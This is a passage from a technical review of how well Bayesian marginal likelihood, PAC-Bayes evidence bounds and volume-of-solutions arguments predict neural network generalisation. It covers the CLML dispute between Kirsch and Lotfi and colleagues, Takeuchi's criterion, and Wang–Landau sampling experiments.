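The last step of this recipe uses data that the network did not train on, so the CLML closely resembles a validation loss. The two differ in the order of averaging and multiplying. The CLML multiplies together each sampled network's probabilities for the held-out labels, then averages these products over the networks. The validation loss of the averaged prediction instead averages each label's probability over the networks before multiplying across labels.

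Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with two labels and two networks. The first network gives the labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying each network's two probabilities gives 0.09 for both networks, so the average is also 0.09. Averaging the two networks' probabilities first gives 0.5 for each label, and a product of 0.25. The CLML multiplies first, so it penalises differences between the networks' predictions, even when their average is a good prediction.

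Andreas Kirsch, writing for ICLR Blogposts, read the code behind the first version of the paper and found that it averaged the predictions before computing the loss. The published CLML results for the CIFAR networks were therefore the validation loss of the averaged prediction, after training on 80% of the data. Unsurprisingly, this loss correlates with test accuracy. Kirsch also argued that the validation loss predicts accuracy at least as well as the real CLML does.

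Lotfi and colleagues accepted the first point and disputed the second in a 2022 reply, which Kirsch prints in full. They wrote that the error affected one panel of one figure and that the corrected results were qualitatively the same. Most of their other experiments used exact formulas and did not depend on the CLML code. They had also found that the CLML correlated better with accuracy than a validation loss did. They had offered the CLML as a small change to the marginal likelihood, not as a replacement for cross-validation.

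Kirsch answered that the reply had used a different validation loss, that of the single trained network. The loss of the averaged prediction, which the first version had computed by mistake, correlated with accuracy better than the corrected CLML did. Kirsch based this on figures from two versions of the paper and did not rerun the experiment. The extended version of Lotfi and colleagues' paper supports part of the argument. On CIFAR-100 with a prior precision of 0.1, both the CLML and the averaged validation loss correlated positively with accuracy, while the single-network loss correlated negatively overall because it failed for the ResNets. The disagreement was therefore largely about which validation loss to use, and there is no good evidence that the CLML improves on the averaged loss.

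Kirsch also overlaid the two corrected plots and found that, for the convolutional networks, the CLML almost coincided with the single network's validation loss. The way the CLML is estimated makes this likely. The log of the average probability over 20 networks is at most log 20, or 3.0, below the log probability from the best network. Spread over the 7,500 images that make up 15% of the training set, this is 0.0004 per image, so the estimated CLML equals the validation loss of the best sampled network to that accuracy. Using 100 samples, as Lotfi and colleagues did in their reply, raises the limit only to 0.0006. In a true CLML, the posterior would adapt to the held-out images one after another, which a few dozen samples cannot reproduce.

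Neither the marginal likelihood nor the conditional log marginal likelihood (CLML) always picks the model that generalises best. Kirsch compared three Bayesian regressions with 64 inputs, each with some error in its prior and noise level. The full marginal likelihood did not identify the best predictor at any sample size up to 500. The CLML, conditioned on half the data, did so only after about 400 examples. Kirsch concludes that cross-validation suits a model that will stay fixed after training, whereas the marginal likelihood and the CLML suit one that keeps learning from each new example.

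### What the marginal likelihood offers over held-out data

If a validation loss ranks trained networks at least as well and takes less compute, the marginal likelihood is worth using only for tasks where validation is awkward. The clearest example is tuning many hyperparameters at once. A validation loss depends on a prior precision only through the trained weights, so each new setting normally requires another training run. The Laplace estimate of F contains the precision explicitly, so its gradient with respect to the precision takes little compute. Immer and colleagues tuned around 400 hyperparameters in a single ResNet, for which a grid with only two values each would have more than 10¹²⁰ combinations.

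The CLML can also be differentiated in models where it has an exact formula. Lotfi and colleagues used it for deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs of a Gaussian process and all the network's weights are hyperparameters. With a few hundred training examples or fewer, tuning by the CLML gave lower test errors than tuning by the marginal likelihood, and the advantage shrank as the data increased. When the task was to estimate the angle of a head from a photograph, using the CLML reduced the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel and from 0.10 to 0.076 with another, although the stated uncertainty of the 0.066 is larger than the estimate itself. When the models were trained on one set of handwritten characters and tested on another, the CLML gave higher accuracy with two kernels and slightly lower accuracy with the third (75.6% against 76.0%).

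Learning a symmetry is another such task. A model that must treat a picture and its rotated copy alike is a special case of a model without that constraint, so it can never fit the training data better. The training loss therefore gives no reason to prefer the symmetric model, but F does, because a model without the symmetry puts some of its probability on data sets that break it.

Suppose, for example, that two coins each land heads 7 times in 10 flips. One model has a separate bias for each coin, and the other has a single bias for both, so that swapping the coins makes no difference. Each bias has a uniform prior. The best-fitting loss is 12.22 under both models, but F is 14.37 with separate biases and 13.61 with a shared one, so the data are about twice as probable under the symmetric model.

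According to Lotfi and colleagues, researchers have used the marginal likelihood in this way to learn invariance to rotation and to find how many dimensions a data set really has. Cross-validation can in principle do the same, but they describe it as cumbersome and inaccurate for counting dimensions. Their criticism of the marginal likelihood applies least in these cases, because the aim is to find which constraint holds for the data rather than which trained network predicts best.

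The marginal likelihood also leaves all the data available for training, because it needs no validation set. This matters when examples are scarce, or when their source changes over time and an old validation set no longer represents it. It matters much less with 50,000 images.

### A 2026 test of Takeuchi's criterion

The experiments in this dispute date from 2020 to 2022 and are small by current standards. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of a related quantity, with more than 5,000 trained networks, 12 architectures and up to 134 million weights. The paper revises a 2022 manuscript, so many of its methods date from the same period.

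Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, estimates the test loss of a single trained network:

TIC = (training loss per example) + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. C is the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself, so it measures how much the gradients vary between examples. Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. (The paper prints the training loss with a minus sign and leaves out the 1/n.) If the model is regular and contains the truth, H equals C, the trace is the number of weights d, and the expected gap between test and training loss is d/n. Like WAIC, the criterion estimates the loss on the next example rather than F, so it avoids the problem of early forecasts.

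The derivation assumes a unique best setting of the weights, which networks generally do not have. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable near the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, a network is so wide that its weights hardly change during training, and it behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. They used the number of weights per training example, d/n, as a rough indicator of how close a network is to this regime.

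When d/n was large, the criterion correlated well with the gap between training and test loss. This held for VGG16 and ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, though less strongly than for deep linear networks. H was too large to compute for VGG16 and ResNet-8, so the criterion used only its diagonal or a simpler lower bound. The pattern did not hold for most of the small nonlinear networks with few weights per example. For one with three layers and no skip connections, the correlation was negative even with the exact matrices, so the approximation cannot explain the negative correlation. The theory predicts this failure, because a network that learns new features during training is far from the linear regime.

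The study by Naganuma and colleagues provides limited evidence about choosing architectures because of several design choices. They calculated each correlation among networks with the same architecture and data set but different training settings. They compared the criterion with the generalisation gap, and a network with a small gap can still have a high test loss. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which most image networks use. Finally, they estimated the trace from validation data, which removes the criterion's main advantage over a validation loss.

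Naganuma and colleagues tested the criterion directly against validation loss in one practical task, successive halving, which starts many training runs with different settings and repeatedly stops the least promising. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-8, stopping runs by Takeuchi's criterion kept the one that would finish first, whereas stopping them by validation loss kept the one that would finish third. This was one search on one architecture, and they call for tests on more.

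## Does a bound built on the marginal likelihood follow real learning curves?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on test error, calculated from the training data, that holds with high probability over the random choice of training set. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, derived one whose main term is the free energy divided by the number of examples. They compared this evidence bound with the measured errors of 19 architectures on five image data sets.

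### From the marginal likelihood to a bound

The bound applies to networks that choose between two labels and make no training errors. The likelihood is 1 if a network labels all n training examples correctly and 0 otherwise. The marginal likelihood Z is therefore the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior fits every training label, and F is −log Z as before. The posterior is the prior restricted to the networks that fit. If ε is the test error of one network drawn at random from this posterior, then

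−log(1 − ε) < [F + log n + log(1/δ) + log(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

For at least a fraction 1 − δ of training sets, this holds with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw of the network.

Suppose that log Z is −1,000, there are 10,000 examples, and δ and γ are both 0.01. The numerator is 1,000 + 9.2 + 4.6 + 4.6, or 1,018.4, and the right-hand side is 0.102. The test error is then below 9.7%, and nearly all of that figure comes from F.

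A simplified version of the proof shows why F appears. A network with test error ε labels n independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Networks that fit the training set despite a test error of ε or more therefore make up at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the prior, on average over training sets. Their share exceeds (1 − ε)ⁿ/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets. Dividing by Z converts this share of the prior into a share of the posterior, and setting the result equal to γ gives the bound without the log n term and with n in place of n − 1. The full proof needs the log n term and n − 1 because ε is not fixed beforehand but depends on Z, which depends on the training set.

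More general PAC-Bayes bounds cover the average test error of any distribution q over networks. Lotfi and colleagues quote an early one, which adds a penalty to the average training error:

√( [KL(q ‖ prior) + log(n/δ) + 2] / (2n − 1) )

If q is the posterior above, the training error is zero and the KL divergence is exactly F. The same figures then give a limit of 22.5%. The evidence bound is tighter because it uses the fact that no network in the posterior makes a training error.

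Both bounds apply to single networks drawn from the posterior, not to the posterior-averaged prediction. A majority vote of the posterior can be wrong on an input only if at least half of the networks are wrong there, so its error is at most twice their average error. In practice, averaging usually reduces the error, but neither bound accounts for this.

### Why random networks can fit real labels

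There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign binary labels to 10,000 examples. If random networks produced all of them equally often, F would be 10,000 log 2, or 6,931, and the bound would be 50%, the error of random guessing. A log probability of −1,000 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is 10²⁵⁷⁶ times the uniform probability. The bound is useful only if random networks produce the kinds of labellings found in real data more often than a uniform distribution would, by factors of this size.

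Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this preference in a small fully connected network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, which lists the output for every possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew the weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. They measured each function's complexity K with a Lempel–Ziv compression method, which gives low values to strings with repeated patterns.

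The probability that a random network computes a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two trends cancel and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be complex.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simple functions by increasing the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 in a network with tanh activations. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the larger number of complex functions. They trained both versions from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the smaller weights made far fewer errors when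 the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Choosing uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Training also starts from the random weights, so the change could have affected training as well as the prior. Mingard and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of the likelihood, and the product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found.

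They also discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As long as this limit was above the target's complexity, it hardly affected the error of the network with the smaller weights. But the error from choosing uniformly among the functions that fit the training data grew linearly with the limit. A network can therefore represent a huge number of complex functions without overfitting, if its prior gives them little enough probability.

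### Calculating the probability for a very wide network

Valle-Pérez and Louis calculated Z for an infinitely wide network, because drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images would take too long. In this limit, a random network is a Gaussian process, so its outputs on the training inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between the outputs for each pair of inputs. The sign of the output determines the label, so Z is the probability that n correlated Gaussian variables all have the right signs.

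With only two training inputs, this probability has an exact formula. If the two outputs have a correlation of 0.9, Z is 0.43 (F = 0.85) when the labels are the same and 0.07 (F = 2.63) when they differ. If the outputs are uncorrelated, Z is 0.25 and F is 1.39 in both cases. F is therefore low when inputs for which random networks give similar outputs have the same label.

For a real data set, the calculation has three steps.

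1. Estimate the kernel. For most architectures this means drawing n/10 random networks and averaging the products of their last hidden layer's activations for each pair of inputs.
2. Estimate Z by expectation propagation, which replaces the condition on each sign with a Gaussian factor.
3. Put F into the bound.

The computing time for the second step grows as n³, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis also suspect that expectation propagation introduces a systematic error that varies as a power of n. Such an error would be hard to separate from the slope of a learning curve.

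With these approximations, the calculated bound is not guaranteed to hold. Expectation propagation can underestimate F, and the theorem applies to the posterior of the model whose Z was calculated, not to a finite network trained with SGD. The bound's usefulness for real networks therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### The expected slope

Learning curves of deep networks often follow a power law, in which the error falls as bn^(−α) with an exponent α that depends mainly on the data set. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the average error of posterior draws falls in this way, with α between 0 and 1, then the average of F/n eventually falls with the same exponent. The reason is again that F is the sum of the forecasting losses for all smaller training sets. If the errors are spread thinly over many inputs, each loss is close to the error, and the sum gives

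F/n ≈ error / (1 − α)

For large n, the bound should then be twice the error if α is 0.5, and 1.25 times the error if α is 0.2. The ratio is higher if the errors are concentrated on a few difficult inputs. For example, an input that 90% of the posterior gets wrong adds 0.9 to the sum of the errors but 2.3 to F.

A valid upper bound cannot be below the error on average, so Valle-Pérez and Louis describe their bound as optimal up to a constant factor for large training sets. This result does not extend to faster learning. If the error fell as c/n, F would grow as c log n, and the ratio of the bound to the error would grow as log n instead of levelling off.

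### Tests on 19 architectures

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They gave the first half of each data set's classes one label and the second half another. They trained each network until it first made no training errors, usually with the optimiser Adam, and averaged most results over eight random starts and training samples.

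*Difficulty of the data.* They replaced a growing share of the labels in three data sets with wrong ones, using 10,000 training images. For both a convolutional and a fully connected network, the bound rose with the test error and ranked the three data sets correctly. Across all five data sets, it usually identified the easier ones once the training set was large enough.

As the training set grew, the bound fell at about the same rate as the error for all 19 architectures. On each data set the architectures had similar exponents, and the exponents fitted to the bound correlated well with those fitted to the test error. Their absolute values differed, which Valle-Pérez and Louis attribute to expectation propagation. For one fully connected network on EMNIST, the bound also reproduced a quick drop in the error between 4,000 and 15,000 images, but they found that such detailed agreement was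 not typical.

On 1,000 images from KMNIST, the bound correctly ranked three versions of a convolutional network, with average pooling best, then max pooling, then no pooling. (Pooling combines the outputs for neighbouring parts of an image.) On MNIST, the bound closely followed the change in error as the number of layers increased. At 15,000 images, it also correlated with the test error across ResNets, DenseNets and similar networks.

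The evidence on architecture is the weakest of the three. The main plots leave out the fully connected and simple convolutional networks, which often had large errors that the bound sometimes failed to match. The correlation also disappeared when the training sets were too small. The remaining networks had similar errors, so Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the mismatches came from the approximations or from a difference between SGD and the posterior.

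The Gaussian process estimate of F does avoid one problem of the Laplace estimates in the previous section, because it has no penalty for each extra weight. Once a layer is wide, widening it further adds weights but barely changes the distribution of functions. The prior is the distribution of the initial weights, so there is also no separate prior to tune.

### Comparison with measures based on trained weights

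Most other proposed measures of generalisation use the weights of a trained network. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call such a measure fragile if a small change in training greatly alters its value or trend but barely affects the test error. They tested many measures, including the path norm, which combines the products of the squared weights along every path from input to output.

ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, was trained on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam and the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and had no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ on small training sets, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. This change also reversed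 the path norm's trend as wrong labels were added. The test error was similar under all three training methods.

One cause of fragility is that weights can grow without changing the function. In a network with suitable normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by any positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that training with an exponentially increasing learning rate can produce the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. In their experiment, the path norm and several weight-based PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed.

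A second weight-based measure, from PAC-Bayes theory, compares a Gaussian around the trained weights with a Gaussian prior around zero. Among runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, it typically differed by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.9 for the path norm. But for ResNet-50 it had nearly the same value and slope on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the real learning curves are clearly separate and are flatter for the harder data sets.

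The evidence bound put the three data sets in the right order and reproduced the differences in slope. The comparison is slightly uneven because Zhang and Louis computed the evidence bound on two-label versions of the data sets.

Their test with shuffled pixels is easier to interpret. They trained a fully connected network and ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images, using SGD or Adam and one of two stopping rules. They then either applied the same pixel shuffle to every image or shuffled each image's pixels independently. The ranges in the table cover the four combinations of optimiser and stopping rule.

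| Network | Pixels | Test error | Evidence bound | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | 0.031–0.034 | 0.142 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Fully connected | One shuffle for all images | 0.032–0.034 | 0.142 | 0.08–0.31 |
| Fully connected | Independent shuffles | 0.488–0.498 | 0.532 | 0.11–6.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 0.014–0.025 | 0.101 | 0.02–2,980 |
| ResNet-50 | One shuffle for all images | 0.041–0.060 | 0.170 | 0.02–3,375 |
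| ResNet-50 | Independent shuffles | 0.437–0.460 | 0.504 | 0.08–117 |

A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way does not affect it. ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels being related, so the same shuffle raises its error. ResNet-50 has a lower error and a lower bound than the fully connected network on the original images, but a higher error and a higher bound after the shuffle. This is good evidence that the bound can reflect how well an architecture suits the data, though only two very different networks were compared.

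The bound is much less accurate as an estimate of the error itself. On the original images it is between four and seven times the test error. The terms for n, δ and γ would add only about 0.002 at the confidence levels used in the example above, so the excess comes almost entirely from the estimate of F.

A tighter bound is not necessarily more informative. Zhang and Louis examined PAC-Bayes bounds for compressed networks, which are among the tightest bounds available. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed as the number of training examples grew. The bounds were close to the test error mainly because compression had raised the training error, the other term in the bound.

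### What the bound leaves out

Like F itself, the evidence bound is the same for every training run of a given network. In the table, ResNet-50's error on the original images ranges from 1.4% to 2.5% depending on the training method, while the bound is always 0.101. The bound therefore cannot help in choosing an optimiser, a learning rate or a stopping point. Zhang and Louis regard its stability as an advantage but acknowledge that stability alone proves little, since the number of weights is also perfectly stable yet predicts generalisation poorly.

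The theorem allows for some difference between training and the posterior. Suppose training makes no set of functions more than e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the posterior does. Keeping the same confidence then means dividing γ by e¹⁰⁰, which adds 100 to the numerator. In the worked example, this raises the error bound only from 9.7% to 10.6%. Whether SGD stays within such a factor is an empirical question.

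The Gaussian process limit also excludes feature learning, in which hidden units adapt to the task. Zhang and Louis note that feature learning can strongly affect the slope of the learning curve on some data sets. They chose data sets on which Gaussian processes are known to perform much like trained networks, so the bound's success there does not show that it would work elsewhere. They answer the objection that the bound may measure the performance of the Gaussian process by saying that they use it as "a *calibration* tool, not an oracle". They recommend repeating the tests for heavily augmented data or tasks that depend on feature learning.

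The bound also requires zero training error. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that their theory therefore covers only cases where the amount of data, rather than model size or training time, limits performance. Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises well. The evidence bound is much more relevant to the first question.

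### Does the bound justify choosing models by their evidence?

The evidence bound falls as the marginal likelihood rises. Lotfi and colleagues cite a similar result by Germain and colleagues for the average log loss when that loss has fixed upper and lower limits. In such cases, the model with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest bound. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this does not justify choosing a model by its marginal likelihood.

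They argue in part that the guarantee assumes the model was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Covering k candidate models at once requires dividing δ by k, which adds log k to the numerator. If the search covers continuous hyperparameters, the number of candidates is infinite and this guarantee is lost.

Comparing a million architectures adds only 13.8 to the numerator, or 0.0014 to the right-hand side at 10,000 examples. Continuous hyperparameters also add little if one rounds them to a fixed grid. With 400 hyperparameters and 100 possible values for each, log k is 1,842, which adds 0.037 at 50,000 examples. The objection is much stronger when the hyperparameters include all the weights of a neural network, as in the overfitted Gaussian process that Lotfi and colleagues constructed.

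Lotfi and colleagues' other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a loose bound does not show that a model predicts badly, because a diffuse prior can raise F and loosen the bound even if the posterior predicts well. They add that practitioners often tighten bounds by compressing networks, which makes the predictions worse, and that larger networks often have looser bounds but lower errors. These examples mostly concern bounds based on weights and apply less directly to the Gaussian process calculation.

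The power-law result gives a partial answer because it relates the bound to the error itself. If two architectures have the same exponent and their errors are spread thinly over the inputs, their bounds are the same multiple of their errors, so for large n the one with the lower bound also has the lower error on average. If the exponents differ, the architecture with the lower bound can have the higher error. For example, if two architectures with α = 0.3 and α = 0.5 have equal errors, their bounds are 1.43 and 2 times that error. The slower learner, with α = 0.3, keeps the lower bound until the other's error is 29% lower than its own, which is the catch-up phenomenon again.

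Conditioning on part of the data would reduce this problem. Lotfi and colleagues describe a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the posterior from the early examples as its prior, which replaces the full marginal likelihood with the conditional one. If the first half of the data is used to form the prior, the leading terms for the two architectures become 1.10 and 1.17 times the error, and the faster learner needs an error only about 6% lower to be ranked first. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested only the unconditional bound. The exponents they measured on any one data set were similar but not identical, so their bound ranks two architectures more reliably when their values of F are far apart.

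## Do solutions that generalise well fill more of weight space?

The evidence bound, like most results about free energy, applies to a network drawn at random from the posterior, but the networks people use are trained with SGD or a variant such as Adam. The volume hypothesis could connect the two. It is the idea that networks that generalise well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. If so, a training method would need no special preference for good solutions, because almost any solution it reached would generalise well.

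Chiang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2022. Scherlis and Belrose describe a strong version and a weaker one. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. In the weaker version, the chance that training ends in a given basin, a separate low-loss region of weight space, is proportional to the basin's volume under the prior, however training behaves inside it. They think the strong version is probably false for real networks and find the weaker one reasonable.

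Free energy results carry over to SGD only if two claims hold. The architecture claim is that a typical set of weights that fits the training data also does well on new data. The training claim is that SGD finds solutions with about the same test error as the typical one. If the architecture claim holds but SGD does better than a typical solution, the posterior's error overestimates that of trained networks, though it may still follow the same trends.

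In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as the weights and training set. They attribute the large volume of good solutions to simplicity bias, the tendency of random networks to compute simple functions.

### A theorem about random solutions

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a form of the architecture claim. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights lie between −M and M, and draw its weights uniformly from all those that fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. They assume that a smaller network, of width a and depth b, also describes the data. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network's output is wrong by more than the tolerance is then at most about

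abWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so if the small network is much narrower, far fewer examples are enough than the number of weights would suggest.

Madhow and Wang's proof embeds the small network in the large one in a great many ways, as Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound on λ does. An exact copy has zero volume when weights are continuous, so the proof also shows that the copied weights can all vary a little without spoiling the function, and that the resulting volume is much larger than that of the solutions that generalise badly.

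The theorem explains how the required number of examples scales, but it is too loose to predict the error of a realistic network. For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 (about 9 million weights), if a network of width 10 and depth 2 describes the data, the explicit form of the bound drops below 1 only at about 5.8 million examples. This assumes 10 inputs between −1 and 1, M = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, and leaves out a constant that would loosen the bound further as the numbers of inputs and outputs grow. Wrong labels also loosen it. If a share s of the labels is wrong, the limit is about Ws, which is uninformative at width 1,000 unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

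### Random guessing on up to 32 examples

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a method they called Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that label every training example correctly. These networks are exact samples from the posterior with an all-or-nothing likelihood, the same likelihood used in the evidence bound. They generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that SGD's bias towards certain solutions was of secondary importance.

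Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. In one experiment, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNet networks by SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all of which correctly labelled the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When the initial weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the original study, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales the weights to suit each layer's size, accuracy rose to 96.3% for SGD and stayed the same for guessing.

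Multiplying a whole layer by a positive number leaves the predicted labels of these ReLU networks unchanged, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing. But it does affect SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss and its slope tiny as soon as all the labels are correct. SGD then stops moving while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

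The share of guesses that succeed is the marginal likelihood Z, so these experiments also measure F, which is minus the logarithm of Z. Peleg and Hein plotted F for LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets of different sizes. Making the networks wider left F unchanged and hardly changed the accuracy of guessing, but it improved the accuracy of SGD, so F could not have predicted that benefit. Making the networks deeper raised F and reduced the accuracy of guessing. The accuracy of SGD also fell or stayed about the same, so F gave a reasonable indication of how depth would affect SGD.

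Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps guessing. They compared networks at equal values of a normalised loss, which divides the output by the product of the layers' weight norms. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, accuracy at a fixed loss fell as width increased. Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on the average accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

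These experiments have to use small training sets. A random labelling of 32 examples in two classes has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Randomly sampled networks match the real labels more often than that, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 MNIST or 24 CIFAR-10 images.

### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau algorithm

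With larger training sets, solutions fill too little of weight space to find by random guessing, so measuring their volume requires another method. This method must estimate the density of states, g(A, Q), which is the amount of weight space with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Its logarithm is an entropy, as physicists use the term. At perfect training accuracy, the Q with the largest g is the test accuracy of a typical solution.

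The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates g while it explores. Pakman and colleagues used a version in which every weight is +1 or −1. It works as follows.

1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set a count of visits to 0 for every pair, and set a factor f to e, or 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise undo it.
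4. Multiply g for the current pair by f, and add 1 to its count of visits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are nearly even, for example until every pair has at least 80% of the average count.
6. Reset the counts, replace f with its square root, and return to step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Suppose 1,000 times as many networks have a test accuracy of 70% as have 80%. An ordinary random walk would visit the 70% group 1,000 times as often. In this walk, each visit to a group raises the estimate of g for that group and makes a return less likely. Once the two estimates differ by the correct factor of 1,000, the walk accepts only one in 1,000 proposed moves from 80% to 70%, so it visits both groups equally often. Equal visits therefore indicate that the estimates of g are right, up to a common multiple.

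Because that multiple is unknown, the method gives the relative volumes of good and bad solutions but not F. Calculating F would also require the share of all weight space that fits the training data.

Researchers had already applied related methods to small problems. *Generalisation and the Risk–Entropy Curve* (2022) used MCMC to estimate how the expected loss varies across weight space. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used Wang–Landau sampling on a small fully connected network that had to separate points on a spiral. At zero training error, the most common networks had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

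### Molecular dynamics on small networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended this work to four kinds of task and found that typical solutions generally did better than those found by SGD. At each training loss, they compared the test result that filled the most volume of weight space with SGD's average result. For networks with continuous weights, they replaced the random flips with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and updates them all at once.

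Their image network had 362 weights and was trained on 250 MNIST images. At a training loss of 0.04, the typical test accuracy was about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. As a check, they ran a molecular dynamics simulation at a fixed temperature of 0.005, without the Wang–Landau procedure. Its loss settled near 0.04, and its test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%. The accuracy rose even when comparing moments with nearly the same training loss, so a better fit could not explain all of the improvement. If the loss is an average over the 250 images, this temperature corresponds to β = 0.8, so the simulation was close to sampling from the ordinary posterior.

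A ResNet with 43,604 weights, trained to distinguish deer from frogs on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, also showed a strong advantage for typical solutions. The advantage was slight or absent in a chemical language model, where only the last part of the network could vary. It also shrank as networks became wider. In a regression task on 250 points, it was gone at a width of 1,000, or about a million weights. The baseline in that task was Adam, because SGD did much worse.

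A typical solution can generalise better than the one SGD finds if training settles too quickly into poor regions, such as the metastable states of the binary perceptron. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies this idea to grokking, where test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted the training set. On this account, gradient-based optimisers in effect cool the weights too fast and trap them in solutions that generalise badly. The advantage of high-entropy solutions was larger in this paper than in the earlier work.

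### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why experiments with random guessing had favoured SGD while those with molecular dynamics had favoured typical solutions. They suspected that the size of the training set was responsible, so they trained on sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, with all ten classes. Their three convolutional networks had 75,958 weights (base), 76,282 (deeper) and 151,862 (wider). To speed up the calculation, they divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate random walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. The runs with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours.

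For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with gradients, using Adam and BinaryConnect, which stores continuous weights but uses only their signs to make predictions. The table gives the test accuracy of a typical solution, then the average test accuracy after training with small batches, which they label SGD.

| Data set | Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
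| MNIST | Base | 28.5% / 55.9% | 66.6% / 78.3% | 75.0% / 81.7% |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5% / 46.2% | 70.5% / 77.0% | 72.9% / 80.0% |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9% / 58.0% | 68.7% / 83.6% | 77.1% / 87.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Base | 31.7% / 56.3% | 62.1% / 69.4% | 67.3% / 75.7% |
| FashionMNIST | Deeper | 32.4% / 49.9% | 61.5% / 67.6% | 65.6% / 72.4% |
| FashionMNIST | Wider | 33.4% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 76.9% | 68.1% / 79.8% |

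Typical solutions score far above the 10% expected from random answers, which supports the claim about the architecture. But SGD does better in all 18 comparisons. Its average lead falls from 23 percentage points with 30 images to 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Between 300 and 600 images, the lead grows in three of the six cases, but by at most 1.1 points, which is well within the variation between training runs.

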